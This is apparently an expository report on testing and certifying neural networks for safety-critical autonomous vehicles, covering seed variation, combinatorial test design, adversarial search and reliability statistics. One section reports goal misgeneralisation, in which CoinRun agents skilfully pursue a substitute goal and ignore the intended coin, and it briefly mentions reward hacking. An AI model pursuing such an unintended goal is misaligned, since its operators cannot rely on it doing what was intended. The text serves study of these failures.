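EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests bounds from test data instead, which can only be computed once the model is trained. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard inequality puts the true error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one at 95 percent confidence, however complicated the network is.

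Both bounds assume that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the engineers' collection. Brat objected to this assumption in the first draft. In a NASA study of path identification, the images in use would probably have differed statistically from the training images, so such a bound would have made the team far too confident. The team instead built test sets at increasing distances from the training data and looked for where performance dropped.

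If the network fails a test, the engineers may correct the data, and may then need a new test set. Once the network passes, they convert it to run on the vehicle's computer and repeat the tests, because compression or a different mathematical library can alter its outputs. Finally, they review the data again to confirm that it was appropriate and that the test set covered the whole ODD.

ED-324, the joint industry standard for this work, has been delayed again. In August 2025 its committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

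### Fifty networks from one recipe

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much the random seed matters. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied only the seed. On ordinary test images the copies had almost the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

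The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated photographs, mean accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 copies were about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. Ordinary scores correlated only weakly, if at all, with stress scores, so they were little help in finding the copies that did better under stress.

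D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many models achieve the same ordinary score, and the training procedure picks one arbitrarily. They distinguish it from a fault in the data, such as the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles in one set of skin images. The ink helped to predict the doctors' diagnoses, so training for a high score on those images favoured networks that relied on it. With underspecification, a sound model can score just as well, but nothing in training favours it.

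The same thing happened with medical models designed for real use. The researchers trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Their results varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on images from familiar types. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar camera types but differed markedly in reliability on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new type, but the researchers found that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

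The seed can greatly affect how much can be proved about a trained network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks from different seeds to read handwritten digits, stopping each at 99.4 percent accuracy. They then ran a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image will alter the network's answer. For one size of change, the program succeeded on 54 percent of images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points between seeds, although accuracy varied by only 0.06 points. In a second task, spotting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation of the proof rate reached 12 points. Ten seeds is a small sample, and the program had only five minutes per image, so some of the variation may come from how easy each network is to analyse. Even so, an engineer could not have reliably predicted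 one network's proof rate from another's.

Training ten networks and keeping the best is more reliable for some tasks than for others. Le and Cao split their 100 test images into halves and compared how networks trained from different seeds did on each. For digits, the networks that did well on one half almost always did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For Mars frost the correlation was as low as 0.31, so much of the best network's apparent advantage could vanish on new images.

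Small differences between seeds in ordinary accuracy seem to be mostly luck with the test images, which limits the worry. Le and Cao cite a 2023 paper by Jordan, who found that seeds with better accuracy on one set of ordinary test data did no better on average on a second set. The figures from D'Amour and colleagues fit this, since the differences between their networks were consistent with chance on ordinary photographs, though not on photographs of objects in unusual settings.

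Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that one training method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence such claims need in medical imaging. Suppose the truck's engineers compare a new method with the old one, using one run of each, and report that the new one detects two percentage points more of the people in dust. If scores in dust vary between seeds as much as the pixelated scores did, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $2.4\sqrt{2} \approx 3.4$ points, so the two-point gain could easily be luck.

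### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Some failures appear whichever seed the developers use. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents (models that choose a sequence of actions) to play simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

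Software generated the levels, so the agent had trained on a wide variety of layouts, but the coin had always been in the same place relative to the end of the level. The researchers made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was heading for. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. In another game, they trained an agent with a reward for reaching a yellow line, which never distinguished colour from shape. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

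The CoinRun failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and requires only that the model's behaviour fit some other goal, not that the model represent a goal internally. The CoinRun failure differs from reward hacking because the scoring was correct and the agent scored badly once the coin moved.

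The truck's steering component could fail in this way. If the potholes in its simulated roads lie mostly on the right, training may produce a component that simply keeps left. On a road with potholes on the left, it would then drive smoothly into them. Random swerving would alarm a supervisor within minutes, but this component would appear to drive well and hit the potholes by bad luck.

More varied training helps if it varies what distinguishes the intended goal from a substitute the agent might learn instead. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share can be enough and why a smaller one may not be. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour.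 If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most $\alpha$ from its average score. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at an agent that pursues the substitute.

In their experiments, agents in three maze games pursued the substitute until $\alpha$ reached about 10 percent in two games and 1 percent in the third. The researchers then tried methods that favour levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the intended goal has high regret in the levels that expose it, so these methods train it on more of those levels. The strongest version worked at every positive $\alpha$ they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

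That version relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score, which nobody has for a real road. When it had to estimate that score in the most complicated game, it did worse than ordinary training. The theoretical guarantee also covers only levels the designers' software can generate. Regret-based training can uncover a substitute the engineers never thought of, but only if their simulator can produce roads with potholes on the left.

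### What scaling laws can forecast

Developers can predict one feature of a network fairly well before training it. Average loss often falls along a smooth curve as the amount of data, computation or parameters grows. For $D$ training examples, a common form of this scaling law is

$$L(D) = L_\infty + aD^{-b}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the level that more data will not reduce. Developers fit the curve to small runs and extend it to a larger one. Error rates sometimes follow similar curves. Suppose the truck's detector makes errors on 9, 5 and 3 percent of images after training on 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000. A curve with a floor of 1 percent and $b = 0.5$ fits these results and forecasts 2 percent at 640,000, provided the engineers do not change the method or the kind of data.

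The forecast is only an average, so the engineers could hit their 2 percent exactly and still not know whether the network misses people lying in the road. If such people appear in one image in 1,000, missing all of them rather than none raises the average error by only 0.1 percentage points, and differences in errors on other images can easily cancel that out.

They could fit a separate curve for people lying down, but they would have to anticipate that failure, and the smallest run would contain only about ten such images. Performance on a rare task may also stay flat for a long time and then jump. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study the training process as well as the finished model, cites findings that random variation near such thresholds sorts models into clusters that generalise differently. A curve through the average of two clusters might not match any actual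 model.

Larger models also vary between runs. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with 30 versions of a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. Mean accuracy on pixelated photographs rose from 19.7 to 55.5 percent, and the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. On low-contrast photographs, the mean rose from 9 to 46 percent, but the standard deviation grew from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

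### How much good process proves

EASA's approach rests on the view that process evidence and tests together are enough for a narrow, frozen model. On this view, variation between seeds is a problem for the developers, because passengers fly with one network, which testers can examine as often as they like. Process evidence rules out causes of failure that tests may miss, such as wrong labels or test images that leaked into training. If the model's inputs are a few numbers within known ranges, engineers can fill every cell of the ODD with data, leaving little room for unexpected behavior.

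A sceptic can reply that process evidence is a poor guide to behaviour. The 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained would have had identical files up to the moment of training, apart from the seed, so those files could not have distinguished the best network from the worst. Defenders can answer that learning assurance also includes tests of the finished model, and a test on pixelated images would have told the 50 apart. But somebody would have to think of including pixelated images in the tests.

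The disagreement therefore depends on how completely engineers can list the conditions that matter. The case for EASA's approach is strong for the collision-warning networks in PYCASX, which engineers can check against the table the networks replace. It is much weaker for the truck's camera, where a good process is only a modest reason to accept a detector, though a bad process is still a good reason to reject it.

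### What an evaluator can demand in advance

An evaluator can ask for several training runs and stress tests on each. If a fault turns up in a share $q$ of runs, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs has it is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Ten training runs have an 89 percent chance of including at least one with a given fault if the fault affects one run in five, but only a 40 percent chance if it affects one in twenty. The stress tests must also be able to expose the fault. The developers should report all ten results and choose the network to field by a rule they wrote down beforehand. The evaluator can then test that network on data not used to choose it.

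Developers can afford to train a detector the size of the truck's ten times. For a very large model, they may be able to repeat only the last stage of training. Repeating that stage would have revealed the differences between the eye-disease networks. But D'Amour and colleagues found that in language models the earlier, more expensive stage also affects which shortcuts a model relies on, and repeating the last stage cannot show that effect.

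The extra networks are useful even on unlabelled data. On average, two of the 50 classifiers disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary photographs and 51 percent of those showing objects in unusual settings. The truck's engineers could run all ten detectors on new footage from the supply road and have people label the frames where the detectors disagree. People should also check some of the frames where they agree, because the detectors can all make the same mistake, just as ten CoinRun agents would probably all have run past the coin.

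To catch shared failures of that kind, the evaluator can ask for a list of cues that a model might rely on instead of the feature that matters, such as the colour red instead of a stop sign or the left side of the road instead of a smooth surface. The developers would then commit to a minimum share of training and test cases in which each cue would lead to the wrong answer. The maze experiments suggest that this share may need to be as high as 10 percent, far higher than it would be on most real roads.

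Finally, the developers should keep every network they train, along with its seed, data and software versions. If the truck later hits someone, investigators without the other nine networks will find it much harder to tell whether the fault came from the data or from one unlucky training run. A fault in the data would probably recur after retraining.

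## Choosing the test conditions

Once the developers have frozen one of their ten detectors, the testers have to decide where to try it. The Department of Defense, in its autonomy guidebook, defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". If testers repeat one run a hundred times, they learn how much the truck's behaviour varies in that condition, but they don't increase coverage. (Programmers also speak of code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during a test. It is nearly useless for a neural network, because a single image usually runs every line.)

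The guidebook lists kinds of factor that testers may have to vary, including weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly units, and estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions. The truck gets there with a fairly short list. Suppose its testers choose 20 factors, such as dust, the height of the sun, and the posture and distance of a person, and divide each into four levels. The number of complete combinations is

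$$4^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

At one simulated run per second, testing them all would take about 35,000 years.

Testers can cover every pair of levels in a few dozen runs, far fewer than they would need to cover every combination. Twenty factors with four levels each form 190 pairs of factors, and each of those has $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of levels, which makes 3,040 pairs of levels in all. Every run sets all 20 factors, so it covers 190 of the 3,040. Whether covering pairs is enough depends on how many conditions have to coincide before the detector fails.

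### Designed experiments

Starting from a baseline and changing one factor at a time takes 61 runs for the truck: the baseline, plus three other levels for each of 20 factors. These runs never combine two departures from the baseline, such as mud on the lens and a low sun, so they leave out 1,710 of the 3,040 pairs of levels.

In a designed experiment, testers change several factors together in a planned pattern and separate their effects by calculation. Three factors with two levels each, such as mud or no mud on the lens, low or high sun, and grey or orange coats, give eight combinations. If the testers run all eight, they can compare the four runs with mud against the four without, and use the same eight runs to compare the sun heights and coat colours. They can also check whether two factors do more harm together than separately.

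To save money, they might run only half of the eight. Suppose that the detector misses a person only when the sun is low and the coat is grey, and that mud makes no difference:

| Run | Lens | Sun | Coat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muddy | Low | Grey | Missed |
| 2 | Muddy | High | Orange | Detected |
| 3 | Clean | Low | Orange | Detected |
| 4 | Clean | High | Grey | Detected |

Half of the runs with a muddy lens failed, and none of the runs with a clean lens did. The low sun and the grey coat show the same pattern, so these results give as much reason to blame the mud as the real causes. Testers cannot distinguish the effect of mud from the joint effect of sun and coat in these four runs, a problem statisticians call aliasing. One more run, with a clean lens, a low sun and a grey coat, would separate these two explanations. The guidebook recommends this kind of sequential testing,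 in which earlier results determine the next runs, and notes that the department's regulations require scientific test design.

Designed experiments work best for estimating average performance. If a failure occurs only when several conditions coincide, testers may do better to test more combinations of conditions, even if that means giving up precise estimates of each condition's effect.

### Combinatorial testing

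Combinatorial testing aims to include every combination of levels of any $t$ factors in at least one test. A list of tests that does this is a covering array of strength $t$. The table gives the numbers for the truck. The last column is a lower limit on the number of tests, because any $t$ factors have $4^t$ combinations of levels and each test can include only one of them. Real arrays are usually larger.

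| Factors combined ($t$) | Combinations to cover | Combinations in each run | Fewest runs conceivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,040 | 190 | 16 |
| 3 | 72,960 | 1,140 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 4,845 | 256 |
| 6 | 158,760,960 | 38,760 | 4,096 |

According to the reference entry *Combinatorial Testing*, 45 tests can cover all pairs of 20 factors with five levels each. The truck's factors have only four levels, so 45 tests are enough for it too. The same number of runs chosen at random would miss about 170 of the 3,040 pairs. Adding factors requires few extra runs, because the size of a covering array grows only with the logarithm of their number. Raising $t$ requires many more. The 45 runs can include at most 70 percent of the three-way combinations, and probably include closer to half.

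For conventional software, there is good evidence about how large $t$ has to be. In a series of studies from 1999 to 2004, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined software failures and counted the conditions that had to coincide to trigger each one. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, which involves two factors. Most failures needed one or two factors, progressively fewer needed three or more, and NIST's *Our Research Program* puts the maximum at six in thousands of failure reports. If no failure involves more than $t$ factors, a covering array of strength $t$ is in a sense as good as testing everything. NIST calls this "effectively exhaustive" but adds that it does not guarantee finding every defect. An older page, *Number of Interactions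 Involved in Software Failures*, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive".

### Does the rule hold for a neural network?

The pattern in ordinary software plausibly arises because programmers write rules such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is low", and seldom write rules with seven conditions. But nobody wrote rules for the detector, and each of its outputs depends on thousands of pixels together.

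Learned components also need more repeated runs than ordinary programs do. If a program has a fault that depends on altitude and volume, one run with the right values normally exposes it. But if the detector misses one in ten people who crouch in shade, a single run of that combination will pass nine times out of ten. The testers will have covered the pair in their array but learned little about how the detector handles it. The number of repeats they need depends on sample size, which belongs with the calculation of how much testing a claim requires.

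The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report for the Pentagon's operational test office, offers some evidence that listed factors affect a network's performance. Its researchers trained 31 versions of a small object detector on RarePlanes, a collection of overhead images of aircraft. For each version, they withheld one level of one factor from the training data, such as a season, a type of landscape or an hour of the day. Withholding levels of the real factors had a statistically significant effect on performance, but withholding levels of a control factor with random values did not. Image resolution, landscape and hour affected every measure they used, while season affected only the share of aircraft the detector found.

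This is a useful check on a list of factors because it can expose one that makes no difference. But the researchers withheld only one level at a time, so the experiment cannot show how many factors a network's failures involve. They also warn that adapting combinatorial testing from software "is not direct". To test one row of the array, the truck's testers have to find or stage a scene with all 20 features, and may wait months for the right weather, whereas a software tester can write the row down and run it.

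For the truck, then, the pairwise array is a minimum. It takes only 45 runs and catches simple failures that a haphazard plan might miss. Testers who call it exhaustive are relying on evidence from another kind of system.

### Comparing training, test and field data

The same counting can show whether the testers' images resemble the road. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines two measures. The first, $t$-way combinatorial coverage, is the share of all valid $t$-way combinations that a dataset contains. The second compares two datasets with each other. If $D_S^t$ and $D_T^t$ are the sets of $t$-way combinations in datasets $S$ and $T$, the set-difference coverage of $T$ relative to $S$ is

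$$\frac{|D_T^t \setminus D_S^t|}{|D_T^t|}$$

This is the share of combinations in $T$ that are missing from $S$. It is 0 if $S$ has all of them and 1 if $S$ has none.

Suppose the truck's training images contain 2,700 of the 3,040 pairs, and a month of footage from the supply road contains 2,000. If 100 of those 2,000 never occur in the training images, the field footage scores 5 percent relative to the training data, and the developers know which 100 pairs to collect. If 500 of the 2,000 never occur in the test images, the footage scores 25 percent relative to the test data, and the testers know which 500 pairs their results do not cover. The score depends on the order in which the two datasets are compared. The training images score 30 percent relative to the field footage because they contain 800 pairs that the footage does not, but these extra pairs are mostly harmless.

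With these measures, testers can calculate the comparisons that the Pentagon's manual on operational testing calls for. Some evidence indicates that the gaps they find are real weaknesses. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that models performed more variably on test images with combinations absent from training than on images with combinations seen in training. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which datasets with greater coverage produced better models.

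Both measures count a combination as present if it occurs once. A single photograph of a person lying on wet ground is enough to meet that standard, though a detector learns little from one photograph. The center's researchers therefore also measured how often each combination occurs. They found signs of a link between frequency and performance, particularly in unbalanced data, but the relationship was not clear. They suspect that beyond some threshold more examples stop helping, but they have not yet found that threshold.

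The result also depends on how the testers divide each factor into levels. If they merge each factor's four levels into two, the number of pairs falls from 3,040 to 760, and coverage will usually rise even with no new images. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the levels before considering the coverage percentage.

### Searching for failures

Testers can draw up a covering array before the first run because it doesn't depend on any results. In an adaptive method, each result influences the choice of the next test, so testers run fewer tests in conditions where the detector is clearly reliable.

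Boundary search looks for the places where performance changes quickly. Suppose the detector finds a person when visibility is 100 metres and misses the same person at 30 metres. The testers try 65 metres. If the detector succeeds, the boundary probably lies between 30 and 65, so they next try the point halfway between. Six such steps narrow the 70-metre gap to about one metre, whereas testing at every metre would take about 70 runs. With 20 factors, the boundary is a surface rather than a point. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) handles this with a support vector machine, an algorithm that separates passing from failing tests with a surface placed as far as possible from the nearest test of each kind. The surface then guides the choice of further tests.

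The Department of Defense recommends boundary search on models of the system, partly to choose where to run live tests. Boundary search suits a truck whose performance declines steadily as dust thickens. It is less suitable for isolated failures, such as a detector failing in a narrow band around 80 metres, because testers who have seen the detector pass at 100 and 65 metres have no reason to test the distances in between.

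Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Testers run the system in a simulator together with an adversary, a second program that they train by reinforcement learning. At each moment the adversary picks a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's pace or noise in the camera. The simulator moves everything forward one step and reports whether a failure has occurred. The adversary scores well if it causes a failure with disturbances that are likely in real life. If $p(x_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ at step $t$, it seeks the sequence with the largest value of

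$$\sum_{t} \log p(x_t)$$

among all the sequences that end in failure.

The sum keeps the adversary from relying on very unlikely events. Suppose the adversary can make the truck hit a pedestrian in two ways: with one lunge five standard deviations from normal walking, or with three hesitations of 1.5 standard deviations each. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the hesitations are about 9,000 times as likely, so the adversary learns to produce them, although a test engineer would probably have thought of the lunge first.

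*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies the method to ships, reports that Lee and colleagues used it to find the most likely trajectories to a mid-air collision for a prototype collision-avoidance system. The method is convenient for neural networks because the tester doesn't need to see inside the system, but it does need a believable $p$. If the testers misjudge how people walk beside a supply road, the failure the method finds may not be the most likely one on that road.

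### From failures to a failure rate

Suppose testers find 50 failures in 1,000 runs of a search. It would be wrong to report a failure rate of 5 percent, because the search was designed to find failures. The figure measures how well the search found them, and a better algorithm would have produced a higher one.

The straightforward way to estimate a failure rate is representative sampling, in which testers draw each condition as often as it occurs in use. The distribution of these frequencies is called the operational profile. Representative sampling gives an unbiased estimate, but it can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a person is lying on wet ground in one encounter in 1,000, and the detector misses a tenth of those people and nobody else. The failure rate is then one in 10,000. Testers who run 10,000 representative encounters have a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures, and even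 if they see one, they may learn little about its cause.

With importance sampling, they can test the difficult condition more often and correct for it afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ in use and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests. The testers give each failure a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$ and estimate the failure rate from $N$ tests as

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{failures}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

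If they devote half of 1,000 tests to people lying on wet ground, they can expect about 50 failures among those 500. Each failure has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000$, or one in 10,000. They get the right answer with a tenth of the tests, and they also have 50 failures to study.

The correction depends on knowing $p$. If people lie on wet ground three times as often as the testers assumed, the true rate is three times their estimate. The estimate is also sensitive to failures in the other 500 runs, which looked unimportant. These runs cover all remaining conditions, so each has a weight of about 2, and a single unexpected failure among them would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it 21 times as large. Such a failure would show that the testers' idea of where the detector fails was incomplete, though they may be tempted to dismiss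 it as a fluke.

In an influential 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues combined search with importance sampling. They trained the simulated traffic around an automated vehicle to create dangerous situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this because most driving is uneventful and the few informative moments get lost. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. The trained traffic drove normally most of the time and made hostile manoeuvres only at selected moments. Because the researchers knew how much more often these manoeuvres occurred than in ordinary traffic, they could weight the crashes accordingly and estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic from much less driving. They also tried the method with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

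Importance weights can also serve other purposes, so it is worth checking what a method corrects. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) starts from a surrogate, a fast-running model that predicts where a system will fail, and uses weights to adapt it to the system under test when data are scarce. This finds failures more efficiently but doesn't estimate how often they would occur on the road.

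### What newer searches find

Much recent work concentrates on finding failures. In search-based testing, engineers treat the choice of test as an optimisation problem. They run random scenarios in a simulator and score each one, for example by how close the truck came to a pedestrian. They then mix the settings of the near misses, make small random changes to create new scenarios, and repeat the process until the budget runs out. Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023), in *OpenSBT*, describe open-source software that connects such algorithms to driving simulators. They used it to test automatic emergency braking with the car-parts maker DENSO. A later project, *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023), turned the ranges in a valet-parking system's ODD into scenarios and used OpenSBT to look for the critical ones.

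Engineers often score scenarios in two ways, such as a car's distance from a pedestrian and its speed at that moment. A search algorithm then keeps each scenario that no other beats on one score without doing worse on the other. These scenarios form the Pareto front. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, asked whether this approach finds the full range of failures. In one of their two cases, a pedestrian crossed the path of a car with an automated parking system, and they varied only the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian set off. They ran an even grid of tests across the whole range of these three values to map where the system failed, then measured the distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure an algorithm had found.

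Neither of the two algorithms they tried covered the failures better than random testing, in the parking case or in a second case with handwritten digits. They explain that with two scores, the failures fill an area, while the Pareto front is only a line through it. An algorithm that converges on the line explores little of the rest of the area, and the milder failures there may have different causes. Adding steps to diversify the search closed about half of the gap on average, but the algorithms still did not beat random testing.

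Pareto search did clearly beat random search in *TESTNAV* (2026), but that study had a different aim. It looks for the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs between degrading a model's performance and keeping the input close to the original. Its search found the entire front up to 2.15 times as early as the other methods that also found all of it, but it had to run between 36 and 89 percent of all possible configurations. That is feasible for a small set of configurations but not for a trillion. Pareto search is a reasonable choice for testers who want these trade-offs. To find out how many kinds of failure there are, they should spend part of the budget on random or evenly spread tests. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) also recommends evenly spread tests when nobody knows where the failures lie, and cautions that testing only the hardest tasks may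 not be enough.

Rewarding novelty is another way to stop a search from finding the same failure repeatedly. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) choose each batch of tests on the real system by how likely the system is to fail and how different the scenarios are from those already tried. They estimate the likelihood of failure by combining results from the real system with many results from a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator, and they give the stand-in more weight where the two tend to agree. Their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and competing searches.

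One experiment used 30 runs on a real four-legged robot to search for commands that the robot followed badly. About a fifth of the runs produced severe failures, while a rival method stayed near the threshold of failure and found no severe ones. The experiment was repeated only twice, so the exact share means little. In a driving task, the stand-in's results correlated only weakly with the real failures (about 0.15), and using the stand-in helped very little.

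A search may also find failures caused by faults in the simulator, which is one of the problems with moving from simulation to live tests. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping systems fail. When the search used a single simulator, 47 percent of the failures it found also occurred in the other simulators, compared with 70 percent when the search ran every scenario in two simulators.

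Military testers also need to cover jamming, false signals and sensor denial. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) report in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the institute that maintains OpenSBT, that engineers have validated the software on ordinary faults and edge cases but not yet on these conditions. They expect the same search to work if engineers replace the braking-distance score with one for jamming. That is plausible for the algorithm, but someone still has to build a simulator that reproduces jamming as it occurs in the field.

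### The factor nobody listed

The truck's testers run all 45 rows of their array on a closed road, with a dummy in the truck's path and, as safety rules require, a recovery vehicle close to the dummy. The truck stops in every run, and the testers report that they covered 100 percent of pairs. In many of the runs, however, the detector missed the dummy and the truck braked for the recovery vehicle. On the supply road, the truck then drives into a man standing alone.

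The decisive factor was whether a vehicle stood near the person, and nobody had listed it. More levels or a higher $t$ would not have helped, because the recovery vehicle would still have been in every run. An adaptive search would also have missed this factor, because it can vary only the factors it is given. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which depends on a description of scenarios that captures the differences that matter. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center tried a sequential method that chose simulated tests to reduce uncertainty about a list of requirements. After 25 rounds, further tests no longer reduced that uncertainty. That is a sensible point to stop testing the listed requirements, but reaching it provides no evidence about requirements missing from the list.

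The testers can partly guard against conditions missing from their list by varying things they have no particular reason to vary. They can use different dummies and real footage of different people, move the recovery vehicle, and change the time of day and the direction of approach at random. If an unlisted condition then occurs in a tenth of the runs, 45 runs have a 99 percent chance of including it at least once. The guidebook similarly recommends automated randomisation in simulation because it creates scenarios that planners may overlook.

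Testers should also repeat a few rows of the array while varying conditions that are not on the list of factors. If the detector finds the person in only eight of ten repeats, something in the scene or image besides the 20 listed factors is affecting the result. The testers can then compare the two failures with the eight successes to look for the missing factor.

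## Calculating how much testing a claim needs

Suppose the truck's detector misses one person in five in a given condition. It still has an 11 percent chance of completing ten repeats without a miss, because $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. Testers who see no misses in ten repeats therefore cannot confidently rule out a detector this poor. They can use the same reasoning to work out how many trials they need to support a claim about reliability, which is the probability that a trial succeeds.

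### The zero-failure formula

Suppose testers want to claim a reliability of at least $R$. They plan $n$ independent trials and will make the claim only if all of them succeed. A detector whose true reliability is exactly $R$ passes with probability $R^n$, and a worse one passes less often. For confidence $C$, the testers have to keep the chance of a wrong pass down to $1-C$. Setting $R^n = 1-C$ and taking logarithms gives

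$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

At 95 percent confidence, a claim of 99 percent reliability needs $\ln(0.05)/\ln(0.99) \approx 298.1$ trials without a failure, which rounds up to 299. A claim of 99.9 percent needs 2,995. Since $\ln(0.05)$ is close to −3, the number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so each additional nine in the claim multiplies it by about ten. The 45 runs of the truck's pairwise array would support a claim of only about 93.5 percent, even if every run succeeded and the conditions had been chosen at random.

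The 95 percent means that a detector falling short of 99 percent would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular detector meets the claim can differ from 95 percent because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

If the testers are willing to accept one failure, they have to count both ways of passing:

$$R^n + n(1-R)R^{n-1} \le 1-C$$

If testers accept one failure, the claim of 99 percent needs 473 trials, and if they accept two, it needs 628. They have to choose the number of failures they will accept before testing begins. Suppose they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, see one failure, and then run another 174 to reach 473. A detector with a true reliability of 99 percent then has two chances to pass, which raises its total probability of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

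Zero-failure tests need the fewest trials, but they reject many good systems. A detector with a true reliability of 99.5 percent, which fails half as often as the claim allows, passes the 299-trial test only 22 percent of the time. One with 99.9 percent reliability passes 74 percent of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore calculates the number of trials from both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

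Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 300 images in ten seconds, but they all show the same person in the same light. For the truck, it is more sensible to count each encounter with a person as one trial.

The kind of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even after trying to treat the missing detail cautiously. For the truck, the choice of denominator also matters. If only 500 of the 50,000 decisions involved a person, two misses are 0.4 percent of those 500, a hundred times their share of all decisions.

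### What an average hides

Four postures and four distance bands divide the truck's encounters into 16 conditions. If these are equally frequent, a detector that fails 16 percent of the time in one of them, perhaps with people lying down far away, and never in the other 15 has an average failure rate of 1 percent. A pooled test that draws conditions at random cannot distinguish it from a detector that fails 1 percent of the time in every condition.

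To show 99 percent reliability in each condition separately, the testers need 16 × 299 = 4,784 trials without failure. They need no further correction for making 16 claims at once, because a detector that falls short in any condition still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that condition's trials. But even a detector with 99.9 percent reliability in every condition has less than a 1 percent chance of passing all 4,784. It would need about 99.99 percent reliability to have a better than even chance. Testing all 576 combinations in the truck's data plan this way would take 172,224 trials, which is feasible with stored images but not with a real truck.

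Pooling conditions takes fewer tests, but the result holds only for the operational profile, the mix of conditions in actual use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. If 80 percent of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model's average is about 84 percent, compared with about 62 percent if the proportions are reversed.

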